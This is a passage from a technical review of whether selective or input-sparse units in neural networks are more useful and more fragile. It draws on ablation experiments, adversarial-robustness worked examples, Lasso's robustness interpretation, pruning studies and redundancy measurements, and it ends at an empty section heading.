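Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured each unit's stability by dividing the change in its response by the change in the image. They scored the units in the first stage of a ResNet-18, switched off either the more stable or the less stable half, and refitted a linear classifier on clean images. Across 15 types of image corruption, accuracy fell less when the network kept the more stable half. We can therefore learn something about the whole network from the stability of single units. Stable responses were rarer in deeper layers, so a fair comparison should use units from the same layer.

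### Ablation and retraining

We can ablate a unit by setting it to zero or to its average response. If the unit is class-selective, the effect may barely show in overall accuracy. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing the ability to recognise spaniels lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. We should therefore record the fall for each class. *Linking in Style* (2024) did this with predicted probabilities and found some classes, such as Border Collie, that no single unit affected much.

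The fall in accuracy after ablating a unit shows how much the network relies on that unit if we leave the final classifier unchanged. If we refit the classifier after the ablation, as Yang and colleagues did, the fall shows whether the remaining units contain the same information.

To measure reproducibility across runs, we show the original network and the retrained one the same images, then match each unit in the first to the unit in the second whose responses correlate most strongly with its own. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, matched units in this way across human brains and scanning sessions. The best match among many units will correlate fairly well by chance. With 100 images and 2,048 unrelated units, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.3. We should therefore choose the match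 on one set of images and calculate its correlation on another. Units that rarely respond need many more images, because a few chance responses to the same images can produce a high correlation.

Retraining may also help explain why a unit is fragile. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit fragile patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. A weakness that comes from the data should return after retraining, but a blind spot may not.

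### Scale and hidden weaknesses

The scale of a unit's output is arbitrary. If we double a unit's response and halve its weight in the next layer, the network behaves as before, but an attack changes the unit's raw response by twice as much. Zhang and colleagues used raw changes, so their scores may partly reflect scale.

Dividing by the standard deviation solves this, but it can make selective units look fragile. If one unit outputs 1 for 1% of images and another outputs 1 for half of them, and both output 0 otherwise, their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5. An attack that shifts both outputs by 0.1 then moves the first unit by one standard deviation and the second by a fifth of one. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) divides by the unit's maximum response instead, which would treat these two units alike but makes the scale depend on a few extreme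 cases. A result that holds on both scales is more convincing.

*Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) gives each unit its own threshold, set so that the unit is active for 1% of random inputs. It then measures how often the unit stays active when its preferred inputs are moved or rotated. The threshold prevents a unit that is always active from counting as robust.

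A search that follows gradients can miss a weakness. Many units output zero until their weighted input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 5 and an image produces 4.9, the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow, although a tiny change would switch the unit on. Highly selective units are at zero for most images, so they are especially likely to look more robust than they are. In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) faced a different zero gradient, at the starting point of their attack on a network's code, so they added a small random change first.

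Guo and colleagues ran 100 searches per unit from random starting points, trying both to raise and to lower the response. They started each search in a ball twice the permitted size, then shrank it. We can also attack the weighted input before the threshold applies. If random noise of the same size changes a unit's response more than the search does, the search has failed.

Measured robustness also depends on the size of the attack. The networks that Lau and colleagues tested withstood the weakest attack, but most fell almost to chance when every pixel could change by a quarter of its range. We should therefore report robustness at several attack sizes.

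### A fair test

To test the claim fairly, we take every unit in one layer of one trained network. We choose one sense of "specialised" and one disturbance, then measure how specialised each unit is, how useful it is, and how useful it remains after the disturbance. The first half of the claim holds if the more specialised units are more useful.

To test whether specialised units are more fragile, we pair each one with a less specialised unit of about the same usefulness. If both groups start with a usefulness of 0.4, and the specialised units keep 0.1 on average while their partners keep 0.25, the specialised units are more fragile. Within a pair, comparing the amounts lost gives the same result as comparing the shares lost.

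Without matching on clean performance, we can mistake a difference in clean performance for a difference in robustness. Suppose fog reduces one network's accuracy from 80% to 60% and another's from 60% to 45%. The second loses fewer points, but it loses the same share of its accuracy and is less accurate in fog. The training method of Yang and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%, which by itself would narrow the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. But the network's error score on a standard set of corrupted images also fell, from 76.7 to 72.4, which shows that robustness improved.

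All of these measurements need held-out data, which are examples the network did not see in training. We should also measure specialisation on one set of held-out examples and usefulness on another. Some units look highly selective in one sample by luck, and they will look less useful in the next even if the inputs are undisturbed. If the second sample is also corrupted, we would wrongly attribute the whole drop in usefulness to the corruption.

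Finally, we should repeat the test on several trained networks and treat each network as one observation. The 2,048 units of a single network share the same data and training run, so they are not independent tests of the claim.

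## When does dependence on few inputs make a unit brittle?

Here, a "specialised" unit is one that depends on few inputs. A unit that depends on a single input can be as useful as one that depends on a hundred. A worked example shows which of the two fails first under each kind of disturbance.

The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input is the label multiplied by a signal strength, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The narrow unit reads one input with a signal strength of 2. The broad unit reads 100 other inputs, each with a signal strength of 0.2, multiplies each by 0.1 and adds up the results. Its total signal is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, and its noise variance is 100 × 0.1² = 1. The two units therefore have the same signal and noise. If a positive response counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, both are right 97.7% of the time.

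| Disturbance | Accuracy of the narrow unit | Accuracy of the broad unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Worst-case change of up to 0.1 in every input | 97.1% | 84.1% |
| Worst-case change of Euclidean length 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Worst-case changes that add up to 1 | 84.1% | 97.1% |
| Extra independent noise of variance 1 in every input | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Deletion of the most important input | 50% | 97.7% |

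An attacker who can change every input by 0.1 lowers the narrow unit's signal from 2 to 1.9. The same attacker lowers the broad unit's signal from 2 to 1, because each of its hundred inputs contributes a drop of 0.01. If the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited to 1, the attacker can lower either signal to 1, by moving the narrow unit's input by 1 or each of the broad unit's inputs by 0.1. If the sizes of the changes can add up to at most 1, the narrow unit can still lose 1, but the broad unit loses at most 0.1 because none of its weights is larger than 0.1.

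Goh's formula, in which the damage is proportional to the dual norm of the weights, gives the same results. When the sum of the changes is limited, the dual norm is the largest weight. For the three limits in turn, the broad unit's dual norms are 10, 1 and 0.1, and the narrow unit's dual norm is always 1.

Deleting an input sets it to zero, which leaves the narrow unit with no information. The broad unit would have to lose 75 of its inputs before its accuracy fell to 84.1%. Even if an attacker deletes the most damaging input for each example, the broad unit is still right about 96% of the time.

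Average-case perturbations affect the two units equally only if the noise is independent for each input. A change in brightness, for example, shifts all the pixels together. If every input shifts by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the broad unit's accuracy falls to 92.1% while the narrow unit's stays at 97.7%.

### Strong inputs and weak inputs

The broad unit is fragile under the per-input attack because its inputs are weak, not simply because it has many of them. If an input has signal s and weight w, an attack of size ε reduces its contribution from ws to w(s − ε), so the input helps only if its signal exceeds ε. The broad unit's inputs stop helping when ε reaches 0.2 and become misleading beyond that. At 0.4 its accuracy is 2.3%, compared with 94.5% for the narrow unit. A broad unit with a hundred strong inputs would not have this problem, but it would also be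 far more accurate on clean data. If two units are equally useful, the broader one has to rely on weaker inputs.

A unit of intermediate width avoids most of the weakness to both per-input attacks and deletion. Suppose a unit reads ten inputs with equal signals and has the same clean accuracy of 97.7%. Its accuracy falls to 95.4% under the per-input attack of 0.1 and to 97.1% after it loses an input. The per-input attack removes signal in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, while most of the protection against deletion comes from the first few extra inputs.

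A single unit may be able to withstand both a small attack and the loss of its strongest input. A unit that reads all 101 inputs, with weights proportional to their signals, is right 99.8% of the time on clean data. Its accuracy is 98.0% under the per-input attack of 0.1 and 97.7% after losing its strongest input, which at least matches the better of the other two units in each case. But its accuracy drops to 39% when the attack reaches 0.4, because the weak inputs now push its output toward the wrong answer, and it would be more accurate without them.

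### Why protection against noise can produce sparse weights

The same reasoning explains Lasso, a well-known linear regression method that minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Lasso usually sets many weights to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that Lasso is equivalent to minimising the worst-case prediction error when the noise in each input is bounded.

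Let A be a table of training data with a row for each example and a column for each input, and let b be the list of targets. An attacker may change column i by any amount up to a Euclidean length of c_i. We want the weights w that give the smallest error after the most damaging change. Xu and colleagues showed that these weights minimise

‖b − Aw‖ + Σ c_i|w_i|

The first term is the Euclidean length of the list of errors. The proof has two steps:

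1. A change to column i alters the list of errors by that change times w_i, so it adds at most c_i|w_i| to the length. All the changes together add at most the sum of these amounts.
2. The attacker can reach this maximum by making every change point in the same direction as the existing errors, with its sign chosen so that the effects add up.

If all the limits are equal, this is Lasso. The usual version squares the error, which only changes how strong the penalty has to be.

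The result depends on the attacker having a separate limit for each input. Xu and colleagues show that if one Euclidean limit covers the whole table, the penalty becomes the Euclidean length of the weights, which does not favour sparse weights. Their theorem also covers a limit on the sum of the column changes. The penalty is then the largest weight, which favours spreading the weight over many inputs. These penalties match the three worst-case attacks in the worked example. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) adds the elastic net, which combines Lasso's penalty with a Euclidean one. It protects against a combination of separate noise in each input and noise across the whole table.

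Xu and colleagues also explain that an input's weight becomes exactly zero if the permitted noise could remove its correlation with the target and with the inputs the model does use. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes Lasso's sparsity as a consequence of its robustness, because the best strategy under attack is to rely only on the most stable inputs.

However, not every sparse unit is robust. A unit that reads a single input with a signal of 0.2 is as sparse as the narrow unit, but a change of 0.2 erases its signal. Lasso protects against bounded noise by choosing strong inputs, but it does not protect against the loss of an input.

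### Sparse models can change with the training data

Sparse models can be sensitive to changes in the training data. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing one training example can make only a small difference to its error on any possible test example. For ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, the largest possible difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Xu and colleagues proved that for Lasso, which favours sparse models, it need not shrink at all.

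The proof uses a dataset that contains every input twice. The two copies are identical in every training example except the last. In that example, the first copies are all zero, the second copies are not, and the target is zero. Lasso can put all its weight on the first copies, which correctly predicts zero for the last example. If we remove that example, the copies are indistinguishable, and Lasso can just as well put all its weight on the second copies. Its prediction for the removed example can then be as bad as any prediction Lasso could make from a single set of the inputs.

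Ridge regression would share the weight between identical copies of an input, because splitting a weight of 1 into two halves reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5. The sum of absolute values stays at 1, so sharing does not reduce Lasso's penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) extended the result beyond Lasso in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, showing that a sparse algorithm cannot be stable.

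The theorem gives us reason to expect that input-sparse units will reproduce poorly when we retrain on another sample. If a spaniel's left and right ears always appear together, a sparse unit may depend on the left ear after one training run and the right ear after the next. But the theorem describes the worst case, where inputs are exact copies and Lasso happens to break the tie between them unfavourably, so we can't infer from it how often real units switch inputs.

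The theorem is compatible with Lasso's robustness to noise because the noise changes input values by a limited amount, while removing an example can change which of two equally good inputs the model uses.

### Training for missing inputs

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers to stay accurate when inputs are missing. They assumed that an attacker would delete up to K inputs from each example. For a given set of weights, the worst deletion is easy to find because it removes the K inputs that contribute most to the correct answer. Training then minimises the error after these deletions.

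One experiment compared the deletion-trained classifier with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that tries to separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible, on an artificial dataset where one of 20 inputs was much more informative than the rest. The more often that input was missing from the test data, the more errors the support vector machine made, while the deletion-trained classifier's error stayed roughly constant.

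The same happened with handwritten digits. Globerson and Roweis trained both classifiers on 50 images of each digit, using 12 pairs of digits that are hard to tell apart. They then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. Accuracy fell for both classifiers, but less for the one trained to handle deletions. The best value of K was well below the number of pixels deleted, since random deletions do less harm than worst-case ones. When 50 pixels were missing from images of 4s and 7s, for example, training for 25 worst-case deletions worked best.

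On a public collection of spam, the deletion-trained classifier did better than the standard one even when no words were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the spam had changed between training and testing, or that the standard classifier had overfitted its 50 training emails. Some of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than from backup inputs. They compared whole classifiers without reporting how many inputs each used, so the experiments support the worked example only indirectly.

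### Fragile units in a stable population

A network can stay accurate after losing an input even if all its units are narrow. Suppose we replace the broad unit with 100 narrow units that each read one of its inputs, and the final step adds their responses, each with a weight of 0.1. The total is the same as before. Deleting an input disables one unit, but the network is still right 97.7% of the time. The network is also as sensitive as the broad unit to a small change in every input, and a change of 0.1 in each lowers its accuracy to 84.1%.

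This arrangement works only if the units read different inputs. A hundred units that all read the same pixel fail together when that pixel is missing.

Harris (2019), in *Additive function approximation in the brain*, argues more generally that sparse networks, in which each hidden unit reads a small random set of inputs, are robust to attacks on a few inputs. If each unit reads 5 of 100 inputs, corrupting one input affects only about 5% of the units. The change in the output is at most the norm of the output weights times the norm of the change in the units' responses, so the output stays nearly the same if only a few units change and none changes by much. Harris does not test the robustness claim experimentally.

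The argument holds only if each unit's response is bounded. In the worked example, an attacker who can set one input to any value can make both the narrow unit and the broad unit wrong every time. If each of the 100 narrow units instead outputs only +1 or −1, a corrupted input can change just one vote. The majority is right about 95% of the time on clean data and about 92% after the worst single corruption. Limiting the outputs lowers clean accuracy by almost 3 percentage points, but it protects the network against an attack that would otherwise make it wrong every time.

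Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, protect broad units in a different way. They multiply each input by its weight, discard the k largest and k smallest products, and add up the rest. An attacker who changes k inputs can then move the total only by a limited amount. For data like those in the worked example, they proved that this method tolerates nearly as many corrupted inputs as any classifier could, if there are many inputs and the weights are well chosen. In their experiments on images, adversarial training protected networks from such attacks only when combined with this step.

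The broad unit can discard its two most extreme products and still have 98 left, whereas a unit with a single input would lose its whole signal if it discarded its only product. A unit therefore needs several inputs to withstand arbitrary corruption, just as it does to withstand deletion.

### Keeping only a few coefficients

We can also make a model's response depend on fewer numbers without removing any weights. A sparsifying front end rewrites each image as a sum of standard patterns, such as wavelets, which are small localised waves. It keeps only the K patterns with the largest coefficients and passes the rebuilt image to the classifier. If the image needs only K of the N patterns, the front end leaves it unchanged but removes most of an attack that is spread over all N.

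In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) proved that a front end that keeps only K of N coefficients reduces the effect of a per-pixel attack to about K/N of its original size, if the attacker doesn't know about the front end. Keeping 2% of the coefficients would make the attack about fifty times weaker. An attacker who does know can concentrate on the patterns that remain, so the reduction is smaller by a factor that grows slowly with N.

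The proof's two main assumptions are that the attack is too weak to change which patterns the front end keeps, and that the classifier's weights are random and independent, with an average of zero. Trained weights are not random, so the theory may not predict the exact size of the benefit.

Marzi and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to an eighth of its range reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. With a front end that kept 2% of the coefficients, the attack reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point if the attacker did not know about the front end and by about 4 points if the attacker did.

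In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to neural networks, which behave almost linearly for small changes to an input. They found that keeping 1 to 5% of the coefficients gave a good balance between removing the attack and preserving the image, as keeping fewer removes more of both.

The classifier behind a front end may give weight to every pixel, so its participation ratio can be high. But its response to any one image depends on only a few patterns, which differ from image to image. The defence suggests that sparsity in a suitable description of the input can protect against per-pixel attacks even when the weights are dense.

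### What happens in trained models?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* analyses a dataset like the worked example, except that many weak inputs together give more than 99% accuracy, while the strong input matches the label only 95% of the time. An attacker who can shift each input by twice the weak signal can make the weak inputs look as if they came from the wrong class.

The paper proves that accuracy under this attack is at most 19 times the error rate on clean data. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. If its accuracy on clean data is 96%, the limit is 76%. More training data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution.

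In the experiment on handwritten digits, adversarial training left a linear classifier with only strongly predictive pixels. An ordinary classifier trained on only those pixels was also robust, so the choice of pixels can produce robustness without adversarial training. Adding weaker pixels improved the ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean images but made it less robust. This still doesn't separate the number of pixels from their strength, since each added pixel was also weaker than the ones before it. The worked example suggests that strength matters more.

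*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* gives a more general condition for such a trade-off. Let A be the accuracy on clean data and S the share of predictions that a disturbance leaves unchanged. With two equally common classes, and a disturbance that is as likely to change a wrong prediction as a right one,

accuracy under disturbance = AS + (1 − A)(1 − S)

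The first term counts right predictions that stay right, and the second counts wrong ones that become right. A more accurate model is also more accurate under the disturbance if S is above one half, but less accurate if S is below one half, because most of its right answers then become wrong.

Non-robust features can push S below one half. In the worked example, a change of 0.4 in every input reverses about 95% of the broad unit's predictions. The formula is only approximate here because a worst-case attacker targets correct predictions. It still shows why relying on such features can raise clean accuracy and lower accuracy under attack.

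*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested sparsity more directly by pruning, which sets a model's smallest weights to zero and retrains the rest. In linear classifiers of handwritten digits, pruning improved accuracy under attacks with a per-pixel limit but not under attacks with a Euclidean limit. For a classifier distinguishing 1s from 7s, the average Euclidean change needed to cause an error went from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round of pruning. Both results agree with the worked example.

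In deep networks, by contrast, moderate pruning improved robustness to both kinds of attack, in small networks for handwritten digits and in larger ones for colour photographs. Guo and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on how sharply a network's output can change. The limit falls as weights or activations become sparser, but the network's actual sensitivity may be well below it. They also report that two other studies of pruning from the same period reached opposite conclusions.

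Too much pruning reversed some of the gains. Guo and colleagues compared two published networks for handwritten digits with heavily pruned versions of them.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under a per-pixel attack | Average Euclidean change needed to cause an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
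| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The pruned LeNet-300-100 was more robust to the per-pixel attack but less robust to the Euclidean one, while the pruned LeNet-5 was less robust to both. Robustness can start to fall before clean accuracy does, so researchers who test only on clean images may not notice that a network has lost too many connections.

Guo and colleagues found a similar limit when they penalised activity instead of removing weights. Penalising activity makes fewer units respond to each image but does not necessarily reduce the number of inputs any unit depends on. In LeNet-300-100, accuracy under attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9% as the share of inactive units feeding the last layer grew from 45% to 76%, then fell to 21.0% when 95% were inactive. Clean accuracy stayed close to 98% throughout.

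The per-pixel attack in these comparisons takes a single step along the gradient, so it can miss weaknesses in units whose gradient is zero. The experiments also compare whole networks. Pruning reduces the number of inputs to many units at once and changes how the network combines those units, so a sparser network may be more robust even if its units with the fewest inputs are not.

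## How much do networks depend on their most selective units?

The first half of the claim is that specialised units are more useful than others. Class-selective units predict their class almost by definition, but networks may not rely on them. Ablating these units tests whether a trained network relies on them, and changing selectivity during training tests whether networks need selective units at all.

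### Switching off selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated units in three kinds of image classifier: a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet (1,000 classes). In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, one pattern detector applied at every position in the image. The researchers set each unit to zero and compared the resulting rise in test error with the unit's selectivity index.

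Ablating more selective units did very slightly more damage in the digit networks (rank correlation 0.095) and less damage for CIFAR-10 (−0.428). In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Depth explains some of this pattern, because units in early layers were less selective and ablating them did more damage. In a layer-by-layer analysis, the negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes at once.

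A unit that helps recognise only one class can hardly change overall accuracy, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how much accuracy each class lost when a unit was switched off. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Switching off an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Summed over all 365 classes, the 0.2-point drop is a net loss of about 73 points, and these two classes account for roughly half of it.

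In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when ablated. Ablating a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Ablating more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class but less to overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues had also found the smaller overall effect.

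The worst drop among 365 classes somewhat overstates a unit's importance, because accuracy on some class will always fall a little by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy than when they removed single units, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

Selectivity alone doesn't identify the units that a network relies on. Hayne and colleagues divided the units in each layer of four image networks into 16 equally large groups, according to how selective and how active they were. They then ablated one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes. In all four networks, the correct class fell furthest when they ablated the group that was both most selective and most active. In one AlexNet layer, this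 moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places.

Linear classifiers, however, could identify a class accurately both from units that responded strongly to it and from units that responded less to it than to other classes. Ablating this second group did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class, so the network did not depend on those units even though the classifiers could use them.

Unit activity may help explain the weak correlations reported in 2018. The selectivity index is a ratio, so a unit with a mean response of 8 to its favourite class and 1 to the rest has the same index as a unit with responses of 0.08 and 0.01, though the second may contribute almost nothing to the output. But setting a very active unit to zero is a larger intervention than zeroing a less active one, so some of the damage that Hayne and colleagues measured may reflect the size of the change.

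Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at a larger scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most and replaced those neurons' activations with those from an altered version of the problem that had a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

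The neurons for language tasks were the most specialised. Disrupting them lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 points and elsewhere by less than 0.5 points. However, Han and colleagues chose neurons for their importance and then found that they were specialised, so their results do not show whether a neuron chosen for its specialisation would be important. Morcos and colleagues tested that question.

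### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues also compared whole networks. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorising individual images. They then removed more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training data. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels and were also more sensitive to random noise added to every unit.

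The proposed explanation is that a general rule covers many examples, while memorised labels must be stored separately. A memorising network therefore uses more of its capacity, and removing a random unit is more likely to remove something the network relies on.

The same relationship appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks trained with various settings, the rank correlation between resistance to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914. At the level of whole networks, then, there was no trade-off between robustness to ablation and usefulness.

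Dropout, which switches off a random share of units during training, gave only limited protection against ablation. Networks trained on shuffled labels withstood ablation up to roughly the share of units that dropout had removed, then deteriorated quickly. We would expect this if training makes just enough copies of each piece of information to survive dropout. Batch normalisation, which standardises the responses of units during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. But it changes much else about training, so the drop in selectivity may not have caused the added robustness.

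### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Training adapts the rest of the network to each unit, so removing one may hurt performance even if a network trained without it would have worked just as well. Conversely, removing a unit that carries essential information can have little effect because other units carry the same information.

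In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by adding a term to the training objective that lowers or raises the average selectivity of all units, so the whole network can adapt to the change. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points at each setting and compared them with networks trained without the extra term. This is a better test of causation because they controlled selectivity instead of observing whatever level training produced.

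| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down by 0.5 points |
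| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down by about 1 point |

The networks had therefore learned more selectivity than they needed, and in ResNet18 the excess reduced accuracy. But some selectivity helped, since ResNet18 became less and less accurate as its average selectivity fell further below about 0.10.

A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading each class detector over several units, so that no single unit is selective but their weighted sum is. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that the penalty reduced their selectivity too, except in the last two convolutional layers. There it barely changed, so selective combinations of units remained even when individual units were less selective.

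Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, even the weakest setting lowered it significantly, and the strongest reduced it to about 25%. Most units still responded to at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already dropped, so inactive units did not explain the decline.

The harm from raising selectivity is harder to interpret than the benefit from lowering it, because adding any strong term to the training objective can interfere with learning the task. A unit with a high selectivity index isn't necessarily a precise class detector, so more precise detectors could still help. The result concerns average selectivity across a network, and the most selective units within one network could still be its most useful. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on current image networks or on language models.

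### When should specialised units help?

Theory gives conditions under which specialisation improves learning. Suppose we want to predict house prices in 100 towns, and the price depends on a different measurement in each town. Every measurement matters in some town, so we can't discard any from the dataset. A specialised unit can combine one town's identity with the measurement that matters there, and stay inactive for other towns.

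*Revenge of Monosemanticity*, from August 2026, proves that this can save a lot of data. Its theorem concerns K clusters and 2K inputs. The first K inputs identify the cluster without error, and the rest are independent random numbers. The target is a function g of one of these random numbers, a different one for each cluster. The function must be bounded and not constant, with a limit on its slope.

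A network with one hidden layer can learn this target from a number of examples that grows as the seventh power of K, the number of clusters, so doubling K multiplies this bound by 128. The theorem compares the network with kernel methods, which predict from an example's similarity to the training examples. One of these, the Recursive Feature Machine, also learns how much weight to give each input, but it uses the same weights for the whole dataset. The error of these methods does not approach zero if the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of K, even when the Recursive Feature Machine is given the exact weights it is trying to learn.

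A single set of weights cannot help because the K measurements are equally important on average. The network succeeds because it can match each measurement to its own cluster. The proof constructs pairs of specialised units whose contributions cancel in every cluster but one.

The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the smallest training error under a limit on its weights, which ordinary training may not do. Another theorem in the paper shows that units specialise early in gradient-based training if their initial weights are very small, but it covers a different target and assumes unlimited data. Neither theorem compares specialised networks with unspecialised ones of the same size.

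The paper's experiments support the importance of clusters. With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine did about as well as ordinary networks, but the networks did better as the number of clusters grew. In a test with 25 clusters and 60 inputs, between 16% and 78% of active units were specialised, depending on the activation function. Specialised units had at least 81% of their squared weight on the two inputs relevant to one cluster, so they were input-sparse, and many were also monosemantic.

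Such units would fail if either of their two inputs were missing. In these data, however, no other input contains the same information, so a broader unit would fail as well. The fragility therefore comes from the task rather than from specialisation.

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, describe the opposite case. They use "sparse" to mean that training leaves a network with few distinct units, each of which may depend on every input. They compare two ways of training a network with one hidden layer. In feature learning, the units' weights change substantially and gather around a limited number of directions. In lazy training, the weights barely move from their random starting values, so the units still point in all directions.

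The theory assumes that the data lie evenly on a sphere in d dimensions and that the target varies in the same way in every direction. With n training examples, the error shrinks as n to the power −β, where

β for lazy training = min(2d, 2s) / (d − 1)

β for feature learning = min(d + 2, 2s) / (d − 1)

Here s measures how smooth the target is. If the target is rough, 2s is the smallest term in both formulas, so the two methods improve at the same rate. If the target is very smooth and d is greater than 2, lazy training improves faster. In five dimensions, for example, β is 2.5 for lazy training and 1.75 for feature learning, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 with lazy training and 56 with feature learning.

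A few units poorly approximate a function that changes slowly in every direction. Each unit bends sharply where it switches on, so adding only a few together leaves bumps between the training examples. A continuous spread of units smooths these bumps out.

Petrini and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real images. On three standard datasets, fully connected networks that learned features were less accurate than lazily trained ones. Slightly warping an image also changed their outputs more, relative to random noise of the same size. For this disturbance, sparse features were both less useful and less robust, so there was no trade-off.

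This result does not hold for modern convolutional networks, which benefit from learning features and become more stable to small warps during training. Even in fully connected networks, feature learning helps when the target does not depend on some inputs, such as the corners of an image. Specialisation should therefore help when only a few directions matter in each part of the data, and hurt when the target changes gradually in many directions that the network's design does not already handle.

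### What is lost when units fail?

If each piece of information depended on one specialised unit, removing most of a layer would greatly reduce accuracy. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* by keeping only random subsets of the units in the next-to-last layer of networks trained on ImageNet. They then trained a new linear classifier on each subset to label a different set of images. With a random 20% of ResNet-50's 2,048 units, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy with all of them.

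Redundancy depended on the task. The table shows the share of units that the researchers could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
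| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Different random subsets of the same size gave nearly the same accuracy, so the information was spread throughout the layer. If k was large enough, a random subset of k units did about as well as the k weighted combinations of units that captured the most variation in the layer. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with a narrower layer, much of the redundancy disappeared.

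Selective units can still be redundant in this way. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so units that each respond to one breed can all help to recognise the broader class "dog" in CIFAR-10. Fewer units can substitute for one another when a task requires fine distinctions, which may be why ResNet-50 needed 80% of its units for flowers. Nanda and colleagues also warn that discarding units can widen the gap in accuracy between classes, much as ablating the bed detector harmed recognition of some scenes far more than others.

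Because the researchers refitted the classifier each time, a network that loses units without retraining may do worse. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was even more redundant than the ordinary one, so robustness to attack and robustness to losing units increased together. No study appears to have repeated these measurements on newer networks.

### What if every unit is noisy?

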